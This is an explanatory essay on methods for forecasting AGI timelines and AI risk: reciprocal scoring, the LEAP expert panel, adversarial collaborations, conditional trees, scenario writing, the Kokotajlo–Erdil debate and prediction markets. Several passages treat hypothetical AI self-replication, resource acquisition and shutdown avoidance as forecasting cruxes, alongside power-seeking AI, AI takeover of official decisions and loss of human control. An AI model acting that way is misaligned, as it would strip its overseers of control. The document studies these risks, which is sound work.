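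Forecasters rewarded for agreeing can coordinate on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. A forecaster who does no work says zero, one who does a quick search says 100 million, and one who models the question seriously says 500 million. If all three say zero, they all win, but if one switches to 500 million, nobody does. The low-effort outcomes disappear if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the work regardless, and everyone believes that careful work leads to the same answer.

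The second condition is hard to meet for AI timelines. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about them. A forecaster who has worked hard and arrived at 2032 cannot assume that another hard-working forecaster will arrive at the same year.

Karger and colleagues also give a model of what a forecaster will report. In a slightly simplified form, the forecaster picks a number f to make this penalty as small as possible on average:

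a(f − truth)² + w(f − others' average)²,

where a is how much the forecaster cares about being right for its own sake and w is the weight of the prize. Write b for the forecaster's private estimate of the truth and c for what he or she expects the others to say. The best report is

f = (ab + wc) / (a + w).

If b and c are equal, the forecaster should report b, which is what the organiser wants. Suppose instead that a forecaster privately gives AGI a 40% chance by 2040, expects the others to say 20%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Their best report is (40 + 3 × 20)/4 = 25%. If they cared only about the prize, it would be 20%. Karger and colleagues point out that a bigger prize leads forecasters to do more research, but under this formula it also moves their best report closer to the expected consensus.

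Their main protection against this is recruiting people with excellent records, because forecasters have less reason to expect bias from colleagues they know to be good. They also suggest keeping team membership anonymous to prevent collusion, and requiring forecasters to contribute visibly to team discussions to discourage laziness.

Private information is harder to deal with, because someone who knows a relevant fact that the other team lacks will earn more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that none of them does is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if only one person finds it, the team's median won't move much unless that person convinces a good part of the team. An employee of an AI company who has used an unreleased model would often do best to forecast as if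 they had never seen it, which could suppress some of the most useful evidence on AI timelines.

### What the validation study tested

To test whether the method reduces accuracy, Karger and colleagues needed forecasts they could check against real outcomes. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 people, recruited online, to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned people to three groups. In the first, the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100. In the second, the same prizes would go to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third group entered a lottery for the prizes.

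On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, the median person scored −0.53 under Brier scoring, −0.52 under reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the lottery group. The difference between the Brier and reciprocal groups was well within what chance could produce, and both groups spent about the same time on the survey. When the team scored each person's whole range of outcomes instead of the central estimate, reciprocal scoring did somewhat worse than Brier scoring, at −0.51 against −0.61. This second comparison is more relevant to AI timelines because a timeline is also a range of outcomes.

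This is good evidence that people will work to predict a panel of experts, but weaker evidence for the full method, because the prediction went only one way. The participants were predicting superforecasters, who were competing for the best Brier scores against real outcomes and so had their own reason to be accurate. In a forecast for 2100, both teams would be predicting each other, and neither would have the incentive of being scored against a real outcome. Karger and colleagues did run a two-way version, in which two teams of a dozen top forecasters estimated how government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams converged on recommendations that the researchers still thought sensible in hindsight, but nobody could observe what would have happened under the policies that governments didn't adopt.

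### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in the summer of 2025 and is due to last three years. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. The expert group is broader than AI Impacts' pool of published researchers. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the second wave: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Another 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part.

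Each wave has a theme, such as science, robotics or security. Some questions will soon have public answers, such as the one about the longest software task that AI would complete by the end of 2026. Others concern distant events or depend on a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, from May and June 2026, in which panelists forecast cybercrime losses under slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert expected Americans to report losses of $46 billion for 2031 if progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. The institute said that the next wave would deal with the benefits of AI.

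*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words that panelists wrote to explain their forecasts in the early waves. It also found that uncertainty within each expert's answers and disagreement between experts each accounted for roughly half of the total spread in the forecasts. A single expert's range of outcomes therefore reflects only part of the group's uncertainty.

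LEAP's main advantage over AI Impacts' surveys is that it questions the same people repeatedly, so the institute can check whether forecasts changed because panelists changed their minds or because the sample changed. It did this with the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Between the first wave and the eighth, nine months later, the average expert's forecast of the level AI would reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the average superforecaster's rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Both comparisons include only people who took part in both waves.

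The Forecasting Research Institute asked the AGI question in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026. It used the definition described earlier, under which AI must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation at a limited cost. The comparison was with professionals' performance in 2025.

Panelists gave the probability that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expected this, assuming that it happened. The median superforecaster gave the same 80% chance as the median expert but a slightly earlier year, 2047 instead of 2050. (A footnote in the institute's summary describes AGI differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar.)

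Multiplying 80% by one half puts the superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2047 at roughly 40%, about double the 20.5% that superforecasters gave for 2050 in the 2022 tournament. Their probability for 2100 barely changed, from 75% to 80%. Experts gave 45.5% by 2050 in the tournament and about 40% in LEAP. Both comparisons are rough, because the tournament used a different definition and only 12 to 15 experts answered. Still, the large gap between superforecasters and experts in 2022 has closed, mainly because superforecasters raised their forecasts.

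On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would match or exceed agriculture's by 2040, while their median answers on the AGI question imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference comes from comparing an average with a median, since a few very high answers raise the first but not the second. Some experts may also expect AI to have that much impact before it meets the institute's strict definition of AGI, or before a majority of the panel agrees that it has.

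### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

In its first wave, LEAP gave panelists three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario lies between them. The institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

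In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out that panelists had not forecast either of those things. The institute had asked them what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of progress at the end of 2030. If AI stagnated completely, the slow scenario would still be the best match of the three. The 28% therefore covers every outcome from no progress to something a little beyond the slow scenario.

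The institute had also asked for a share of votes and reported it as a probability. Bouchard compared this to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption slightly more likely than not might reasonably answer 100%, because nearly all volcanologists will agree once it happens.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied in a personal capacity. Murphy accepted that "best matching" should have appeared wherever the institute reported the result, but defended treating the shares as probabilities. Because no one can objectively score a vague scenario, the institute asks how the panel will vote in 2030, so that it can count the votes and reward accuracy. This method is related to reciprocal scoring, and Murphy cited Karger and colleagues in support of it.

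The defence works only if the future panel is nearly unanimous and right. The institute scores these answers by squared error, under which a panelist should report the share of votes that he or she expects on average. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and thinks that 80% of the panel would recognize it if it came but that 15% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. The expected share is

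0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%.

That is almost the published 23%, though it comes from someone who puts the probability of rapid progress at less than half that figure. It also assumes that panelists did the calculation, and at least one LEAP forecaster admitted misreading the question. In December 2025 the institute corrected its report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

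Bouchard's remaining complaint was that even the slow scenario describes a great deal of progress, and that offering it as the lowest option could raise everyone's expectations. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, thought most of the scenario was close to what AI could already do in 2025. He doubted that experts had found it far-fetched, since they gave it only a 28% chance and left the rest to faster progress. Bouchard answered that a biased question could have produced that 28%. She is right, and the institute's own research shows that the way a question is asked can have a large effect. In a 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the institute asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. Murphy thought this problem was specific to very small probabilities.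 To find out how much the options influenced the answers, the institute would have to ask a second version of the scenario question with a slower lowest option.

The AGI question of 2026 avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities, because panelists gave the chance of a majority verdict.

### Whether forecasting skill carries over

Superforecasters built their reputation on questions such as how Spanish bond yields would move during the Greek debt crisis. One argument for listening to them on AGI is that part of their skill seems general. Karger and colleagues note that they have been well calibrated on subjects from elections to pandemics, and even on simulations of complex social systems. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell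 what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Superforecasters also have less professional stake in AI than the people who build it or warn about it.

In the same study, even the best forecasters were less accurate the further ahead they looked. The year 2050 is about thirty times as far off as the 300 days that Mellers tested. Even if the fivefold advantage lasted that long, superforecasters would forecast 25 years ahead only about as well as ordinary people forecast five, and ordinary people have forecast AI poorly even at five years. Tetlock, whose research made superforecasting famous, allows in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, written with Karger and Atanasov, that the gains from better forecasting methods may be modest and confined to the next one to five years.

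Forecasters may also learn the wrong habits from geopolitical questions. Most wars, coups and defaults that people worry about in a given year don't happen, so a forecaster learns to expect the status quo. That habit leads them to underestimate progress when a technology improves quickly. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%, the Forecasting Research Institute later reported. AI reached that level in July 2025.

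Good forecasters also disagree with each other. According to Hadshar, Samotsvety, a small group with an outstanding tournament record, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 in January 2023, while the tournament's superforecasters had given 1% three months earlier. Samotsvety counted any system that passed a demanding conversational test as AGI, and ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, but neither seems enough to explain a thirtyfold difference. If a strong short-run record is compatible with both numbers, readers can't use it to decide which to believe.

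A good forecasting record is a reason to expect careful, coherent probabilities and few wild claims, but it gives little reason to prefer the superforecasters' 2047 to the experts' 2050, or either to a much earlier date. LEAP has medium-range questions that could change this. In the eighth wave, panelists forecast when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

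## Exercises that bring disagreeing forecasters together

Some researchers have brought together forecasters who disagree and asked them to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change the minds of one side or both. They wanted to learn why the forecasters disagree and what would change their minds, which a panel's median doesn't show. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, after the experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had failed to persuade each other about the dangers of AI.

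### Eight weeks of argument

The institute's study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It was about risk, not timelines. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how they recruited 22 people with very different views on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million.

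The "concerned" group consisted of eleven domain experts, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The "sceptical" group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

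| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the groups' medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its forecast. Argument was only part of the reason. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had started getting attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

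The blogger Scott Alexander had suggested that the 2022 stalemate arose because many forecasters in the tournament had never met the arguments about extinction before, and a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, might not have been enough to absorb them. The 2023 study makes this explanation less plausible. Its participants spent far longer on a single topic, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but the groups still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred.

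The study had eleven people on each side, so its results are weak evidence about experts or superforecasters in general. The researchers also chose participants who disagreed, which left out people with middling views. Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and none of the concerned group were, so nobody can tell whether the groups differed because of their forecasting experience, their knowledge of AI or their social circles.

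### What the groups expected, and when

The groups were much closer on whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by then, and the median concerned participant 88%.

Agreement that powerful AI is likely by 2100 is weaker evidence of shared timelines than it looks, because someone who expects it around 2035 and someone who expects it around 2080 could both give a 90% chance by 2100.

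The two groups differed much more on a question about power. The researchers asked when, if ever, participants would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, and that its power advantage over people was at least as large as the one people held over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Together with the near-identical forecasts for 2100, this suggests that the sceptics expected centuries to pass between AI outperforming people at most cognitive work and AI gaining that much power.

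Some sceptics expected such a delay because they thought AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe harm, and that even an AI able to do most cognitive work would leave a long tail of tasks that require people. More generally, they started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

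The groups' forecasts were more similar over longer periods. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population, or a severe fall in human well-being within the next thousand years. The concerned group put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium. Some of the disagreement about risk was therefore about timing. But the thousand-year question also covered outcomes much milder than extinction, so the longer period explains only part of the convergence.

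### Measuring a crux

Participants spent much of their time proposing cruxes that would resolve by 2030. To compare these cruxes, the researchers needed a way to measure, before the answers were known, how much each one would matter.

Write U for the event that people ultimately care about, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100, and C for the possible crux. A forecaster gives three numbers: the chance of C, the chance of U if C happens, and the chance of U if it doesn't. If the forecaster is coherent, these determine the overall chance of U:

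P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and thinks there is a 20% chance that evaluators will catch an AI copying itself onto other computers by 2030. They will raise their estimate of catastrophe to 30% if that happens and lower it to 5% if it doesn't. These numbers are coherent because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

Their average change, counting rises as positive and falls as negative, must be zero, because anyone who expected to become more worried on average should already be more worried. A measure of a crux must therefore use the size of each change and ignore its direction. The simplest is the average absolute change, here 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points.

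*Value of information* is the institute's name for its measure of the expected change in one person's belief. The examples that Rosenberg and colleagues publish fit a version based on the logarithmic score. A forecaster who believes p expects, on average, a logarithmic score of

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Lower is better, and the value of information is how much the forecaster expects this score to improve on learning the answer to C:

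VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))].

In the example, H(10%) is 0.325. After the question resolves, the expected score is 0.2 × 0.611 + 0.8 × 0.199 = 0.281, so the value of information is 0.044. To make this figure easier to read, the researchers divide it by the highest possible value, that of an oracle that reveals whether U happens. An oracle would reduce the expected score to zero, so its value is 0.325. The question about self-copying AI is worth 0.044/0.325, or about 14% of that.

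A question about a dramatic event can score much lower. Suppose the same person would jump from 10% to 60% after a spectacular AI attack, but gives the attack only a 0.5% chance. The attack almost certainly won't happen, and their estimate would then barely fall, so the question scores only about 1% of the maximum.

The study found a question worth at least 5–10% of the maximum for at least half the participants in each group. One of the strongest was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar body would find before 2030 that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group said they would worry less if years of progress went by without one.

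### Why the gap would barely close

A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them together, so the researchers also calculated how far apart two people would expect to be once they knew the answer. The METR question was the best they found for narrowing the gap. For the median pair of one concerned participant and one sceptic, it would reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

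Part of the reason is mathematical. Suppose a concerned person is at 25%, a sceptic is at 1%, and they agree that C has a 20% chance.

| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If C happens | 45% | 3% | 42 points |
| If C does not happen | 20% | 0.5% | 19.5 points |

The expected gap is 0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 19.5 = 24 points, the same as before. Each person expects, on average, to end up where they started, so the expected gap stays the same whatever numbers they choose, as long as they agree on the chance of C and the concerned person stays the more worried of the two.

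The expected gap can change if they also disagree about how likely C is. It shrinks if C would worry them both and the more worried person also thinks C more likely. Suppose the concerned person gives C a 40% chance and the sceptic gives it 10%. The concerned person's forecast would move to 40% if C happened and 15% if it didn't, and the sceptic's would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. An onlooker who gives C the midpoint chance of 25% would then expect the gap to fall from 24 points to 19.5. The onlooker thinks C less likely than the concerned person does, and so expects that person to end up less worried. The onlooker also thinks C more likely than the sceptic does, and so expects the sceptic to end up more worried. If the sceptic were the one who thought C more likely, the onlooker would expect the gap to widen. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question that widens the expected gap a divergent crux.

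In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI but disagreed about extinction, so questions about those developments could do little to bring them closer. The collaboration similarly found that near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which dominate public argument about timelines, did not look like strong cruxes for risk.

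The concerned group's most informative questions were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI caught seeking power. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Participants may simply defer to their peers, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they would see a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. Either way, the question doesn't identify what the evidence would be.

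### Conditional trees

The collaboration relied on participants to think of good cruxes while they argued. In a separate project from May 2022 to October 2023, the institute got cruxes by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*).

The method works in four steps:

1. The interviewer asks for the probability of the ultimate event. Here it was that AI would help bring the human population below 5,000 before 2100.
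2. The interviewee names events that would shift this probability significantly. Each must have at least a 10% chance of happening, though that chance can assume that an earlier event in the tree has already happened. The events and their branches make up the conditional tree.
3. The researchers turn the events into questions with proper resolution criteria.
4. Other forecasters estimate the chance of each event and say how their view of the ultimate question would change with each answer. The researchers use these numbers to calculate the value of information.

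Step 3 produced 75 questions. One asks whether AI systems will take over official decisions on a large scale by 2030, for instance by freezing assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year or preventing at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters made the forecasts in step 4.

The researchers compared 13 of the questions with ten popular ones from two forecasting platforms, judging popularity by the number of forecasters. This table lists the five best from each group, with the average share of the maximum value of information.

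| Questions from the interviews | Share | Popular platform questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success at aligning superhuman AI | 0.28% |
| AI takes over official decisions on a large scale | 3.55% | The Kurzweil–Kapor bet on the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI | 1.59% | Human–machine intelligence parity | 0.14% |
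| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

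The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, because users choose questions that interest them rather than ones meant to shed light on human extinction, and many of those questions matter for their own sake. The ninefold advantage also means less because the starting point is so low. Even the best question in the table has only about a sixteenth of the value of an oracle.

The scores also depend on eight people's quick guesses about how they would react to events years away, and people may be bad at predicting this. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, once questions start to resolve in 2030, whether the forecasters change their views as they said they would.

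Human–machine parity is close to being a timeline question, but these superforecasters thought they would learn almost nothing about extinction from the answer. This fits the collaboration, where both groups expected powerful AI this century and still disagreed about risk by a factor of more than a hundred. Capability questions could still help in forecasting timelines. If the ultimate question were "Will AI automate most work by 2040?", near-term tests of capability might be among the best cruxes, while questions about pathogens would probably rank at the bottom. The method could be used for questions other than extinction, but the work involved would deter most people, since it took more than 20 expert interviews and 75 carefully written questions.

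### Writing a future from beginning to end

Conditional trees divide the future into separate questions, whereas writing a scenario requires forecasters to put events in order and explain what leads to what. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Charlie Griffin have run workshops in which participants write their own scenarios for advanced AI and then discuss them with each other.

The best-known result of this approach is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, whose authors have since graded its predictions against what happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, described it to Lawfare as a "scenario forecast" that goes through a possible future year by year and month by month. Alexander, a co-author, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that one aim was simply to have a concrete scenario.

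Writing a scenario can expose problems that a bare date hides. Someone who says "2030" may find that they can't describe a believable 2028, or that the AI in their story needs more computing power than anyone will have built. Scenarios also help people find where they disagree. Each can read the other's story and say what date they would expect if the first half came true. If a sceptic's median moves from 2050 to 2032 after the events of the first two years, the disagreement is about those years, but if it stays at 2050, they disagree about what comes later.

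But a scenario describes only one possible course of events, and readers often treat it as a probability distribution. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland explained that the team didn't just write down the most likely event at each point, because the story might then contain too few strange events. Suppose ten surprising events each have an independent 20% chance of happening in the next few years. A story built from the most likely outcomes would include none of them, but the chance that none happens is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A realistic story should include about two, even though any particular two are unlikely to happen.

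Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, so a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Yet people often find a story more plausible when it has more detail, a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Workshop participants could therefore come away with clearer ideas but too much confidence in them.

The year in the title also caused confusion. Lifland said that the scenario's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that his median had moved later by the time they published. The whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years for AI to take off. Both can be true because a forecast with a long tail of later years usually has its most likely year well before its median.

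### Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil

In November 2023, Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared their timelines in a written dialogue. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, used to work at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. After the dialogue, he said on an Epoch AI podcast that he had been too conservative about AI's progress in mathematics.

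Erdil and Kokotajlo met again on Patel's podcast in late November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says he had planned a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed on. He says they mainly disagree about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He puts Erdil at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%.

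Erdil thinks the disagreement is about how likely a software-only singularity is. Even if the world's supply of computing power and real-world data stopped growing, better AI systems would still find ways to do AI research more efficiently, and the improved systems would make it more efficient again. In a software-only singularity, this loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it runs down, perhaps producing ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence in this, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

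Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are close to fully automating AI research, and that this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will then more likely than not accelerate a lot. The systems would redesign themselves and fairly quickly remove their remaining weaknesses, such as the amount of data they need in order to learn something. He thinks people will probably lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals unless the companies slow down substantially, but he doesn't say that everyone will probably be dead in a couple of years.

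| | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion before 2029, as Patel reports it | above 50% | around 20% |
| Full automation | of AI research: slightly more likely than not in 2027 | median 2040 |
| Expected in 2027, as Patel reports it | superintelligence | AI that can beat any video game on Steam; robots that fold laundry at about human speed |

Patel writes that Kokotajlo "of course" expects superintelligence in 2027, but Kokotajlo's own words are more cautious. If automated research is only slightly more likely than not in 2027, and a large acceleration is likely but not certain to follow, he probably puts the chance of superintelligence by the end of that year below 50%. He could still consider 2027 the most likely year, as it was for the scenario.

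Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, so he gives it a 50% chance of happening by then. Around 20 of those 50 percentage points come from an intelligence explosion before 2029, assuming that would lead to full automation well before 2040. The other 30 come from slower routes. He therefore gives a substantial chance to a future very like Kokotajlo's, but thinks a slower one is more likely.

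### Where they part

Forecasters can agree on many of Kokotajlo's steps and still reach different results. Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 75% chance that automated AI research arrives in time for an explosion before 2029. One thinks it would lead to an explosion 70% of the time, and the other 25%. Their forecasts would be 53% and 19%, close to those of Kokotajlo and Erdil, and would differ only because they disagree about how strongly AI research feeds back on itself.

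The available measurements don't settle that. Ten years of progress in six months would be twenty times the normal rate, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was only about twice the normal rate. Kokotajlo can see the doubling as an early stage of the loop, while Erdil can reply that it is far short of a twentyfold increase and that the loop may weaken before progress gets that fast.

Others doubt that the research itself will be automated so soon. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin points out that coding is only part of AI research, and that it takes up less of staff's work as machines take it over. AI is best at clean tasks, where a computer can check the result, because developers can train it on huge numbers of automatically graded attempts. Research also includes messy tasks that can't be checked quickly, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.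 Wiblin also cites METR's rule of thumb that when AI systems succeed on half the attempts at tasks of a given length, they never complete a third of those tasks, so a company couldn't replace its whole staff with such a system. He calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree about how future AI systems would treat people and how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. But both accept that their probabilities are not hugely different, and that the world needs a plan in either case. They also agree that America should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty on superintelligence.

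Patel is closer to the fast side. According to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, he predicts that AI will match or beat the best human experts in every field by 2030. Eleven days before the exchange, he published an interview with Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slowed development. This one-year probability is higher than Erdil's three-year figure.

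Both men had changed their positions since 2025. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* describes an interview from that year in which Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI in 2045 or later and didn't think an intelligence explosion was plausible. By late 2026, Erdil put the chance of an explosion within three years at up to 20%. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's team expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to a Guardian report relayed in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Ten months later, he was back to expecting automated research in 2027. Both men changed their views between conversations, during a period of fast progress, which suggests that events influenced them more than argument did.

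### How much one outcome would tell us

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree most on a question that will be settled by the start of 2029. The strength of the evidence it provides will be the ratio of the probabilities they gave the outcome. If Kokotajlo's forecast is taken as 50% and Erdil's as 20%, a yes would favor Kokotajlo's view by 2.5 to 1, and a no would favor Erdil's by 1.6 to 1.

| | Kokotajlo | Erdil | Evidence |
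|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion before 2029 | 50% | 20% | 2.5 to 1 for Kokotajlo |
| No explosion before 2029 | 50% | 80% | 1.6 to 1 for Erdil |

An observer who starts out thinking the two men's views of AI are equally likely to be right should give Kokotajlo's view a 71% chance (2.5/3.5) if the explosion happens, and Erdil's a 62% chance (1.6/2.6) if it doesn't. An observer who started at four to one in Erdil's favour would still think his view more likely after an explosion, by 1.6 to 1.

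Most people would expect one of the most dramatic events in history, or its failure to happen, to settle more than that between the two men. The measure used for cruxes also gives a low value. For an observer who starts at even odds, the outcome has only about 7% of the value of an oracle that reveals whose view is right. If each man repeated his forecast on a series of independent questions, the observer would need seven "no" answers in a row, or four "yes" answers in a row, to reach odds of twenty to one.

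With Erdil's lower figure of 10%, an explosion would be stronger evidence for Kokotajlo, favouring him by 5 to 1, while its absence would favour Erdil by only 1.8 to 1. Erdil's range also covers three years from November 2026, almost a year longer than "before 2029", so his probability for the shorter period is presumably lower.

How much a "no" outcome would support Erdil's view also depends on why it happened. Kokotajlo's warning assumes that companies don't slow down substantially, and his group now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. If governments imposed a long pause in 2027 and no explosion followed, that would give Erdil's view almost no support. Even without a pause, the result would be little evidence for his date of 2040, since people who expect full automation in 2035 or 2070 could have forecast the same outcome for 2028.

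Some of the two men's forecasts are too similar to test whose view is right. Erdil expects AI to beat any game on Steam in 2027, but someone who thinks superintelligence may arrive that year should expect this too, so if it happens, it will be little evidence for either view over the other.

A better test would resolve early, and the two sides would give it very different probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gave a 60% chance, and another 10%, that AI progress at a leading company would reach five times its historical rate by the end of 2027. A "yes" would favour the first by 6 to 1, and a "no" would favour the second by 2.25 to 1. They would learn more from either result than from the explosion question, and a year sooner. But somebody would have to measure the rate, and METR's estimate for Anthropic had a wide margin of error.

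## Prediction platforms, prediction markets and bond prices

Anyone can forecast AGI on a public website or trade on it in a market at any time. The resulting probabilities change daily in response to news, which surveys and panels can't match. Some economists also try to infer a forecast from bond prices, because lenders should want a different interest rate if they expect AI to transform the economy or end it.

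### Points, play money and dollars

Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, don't bet money. They give a probability distribution over dates, revise it whenever they like and earn points for accuracy. Metaculus combines their forecasts and publishes the median and the middle half of the combined distribution. The points form a public track record, but forecasters can wait a very long time to earn them on AGI questions. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in January 2020 and is scheduled to close in 2200.

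Manifold's users trade with play money, and any of them can create a market, write its rules, trade in it and decide the result. One user opened *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* while he was still working out how to define AGI. He started from the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that employers would generally prefer to a human for remote work. He asked people not to trade until the definition was ready, but they traded anyway. He traded in the market too, and promised to explain his reasoning and to let someone else make the final decision if necessary.

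One trader withdrew because the result would depend on a judgement call. Another always ignored the Turing-test condition in AGI markets, explaining, "I care more about accurate vibes than fake internet points." That trader was forecasting a different event from the one in the rules, but had little to lose because the markets used play money.

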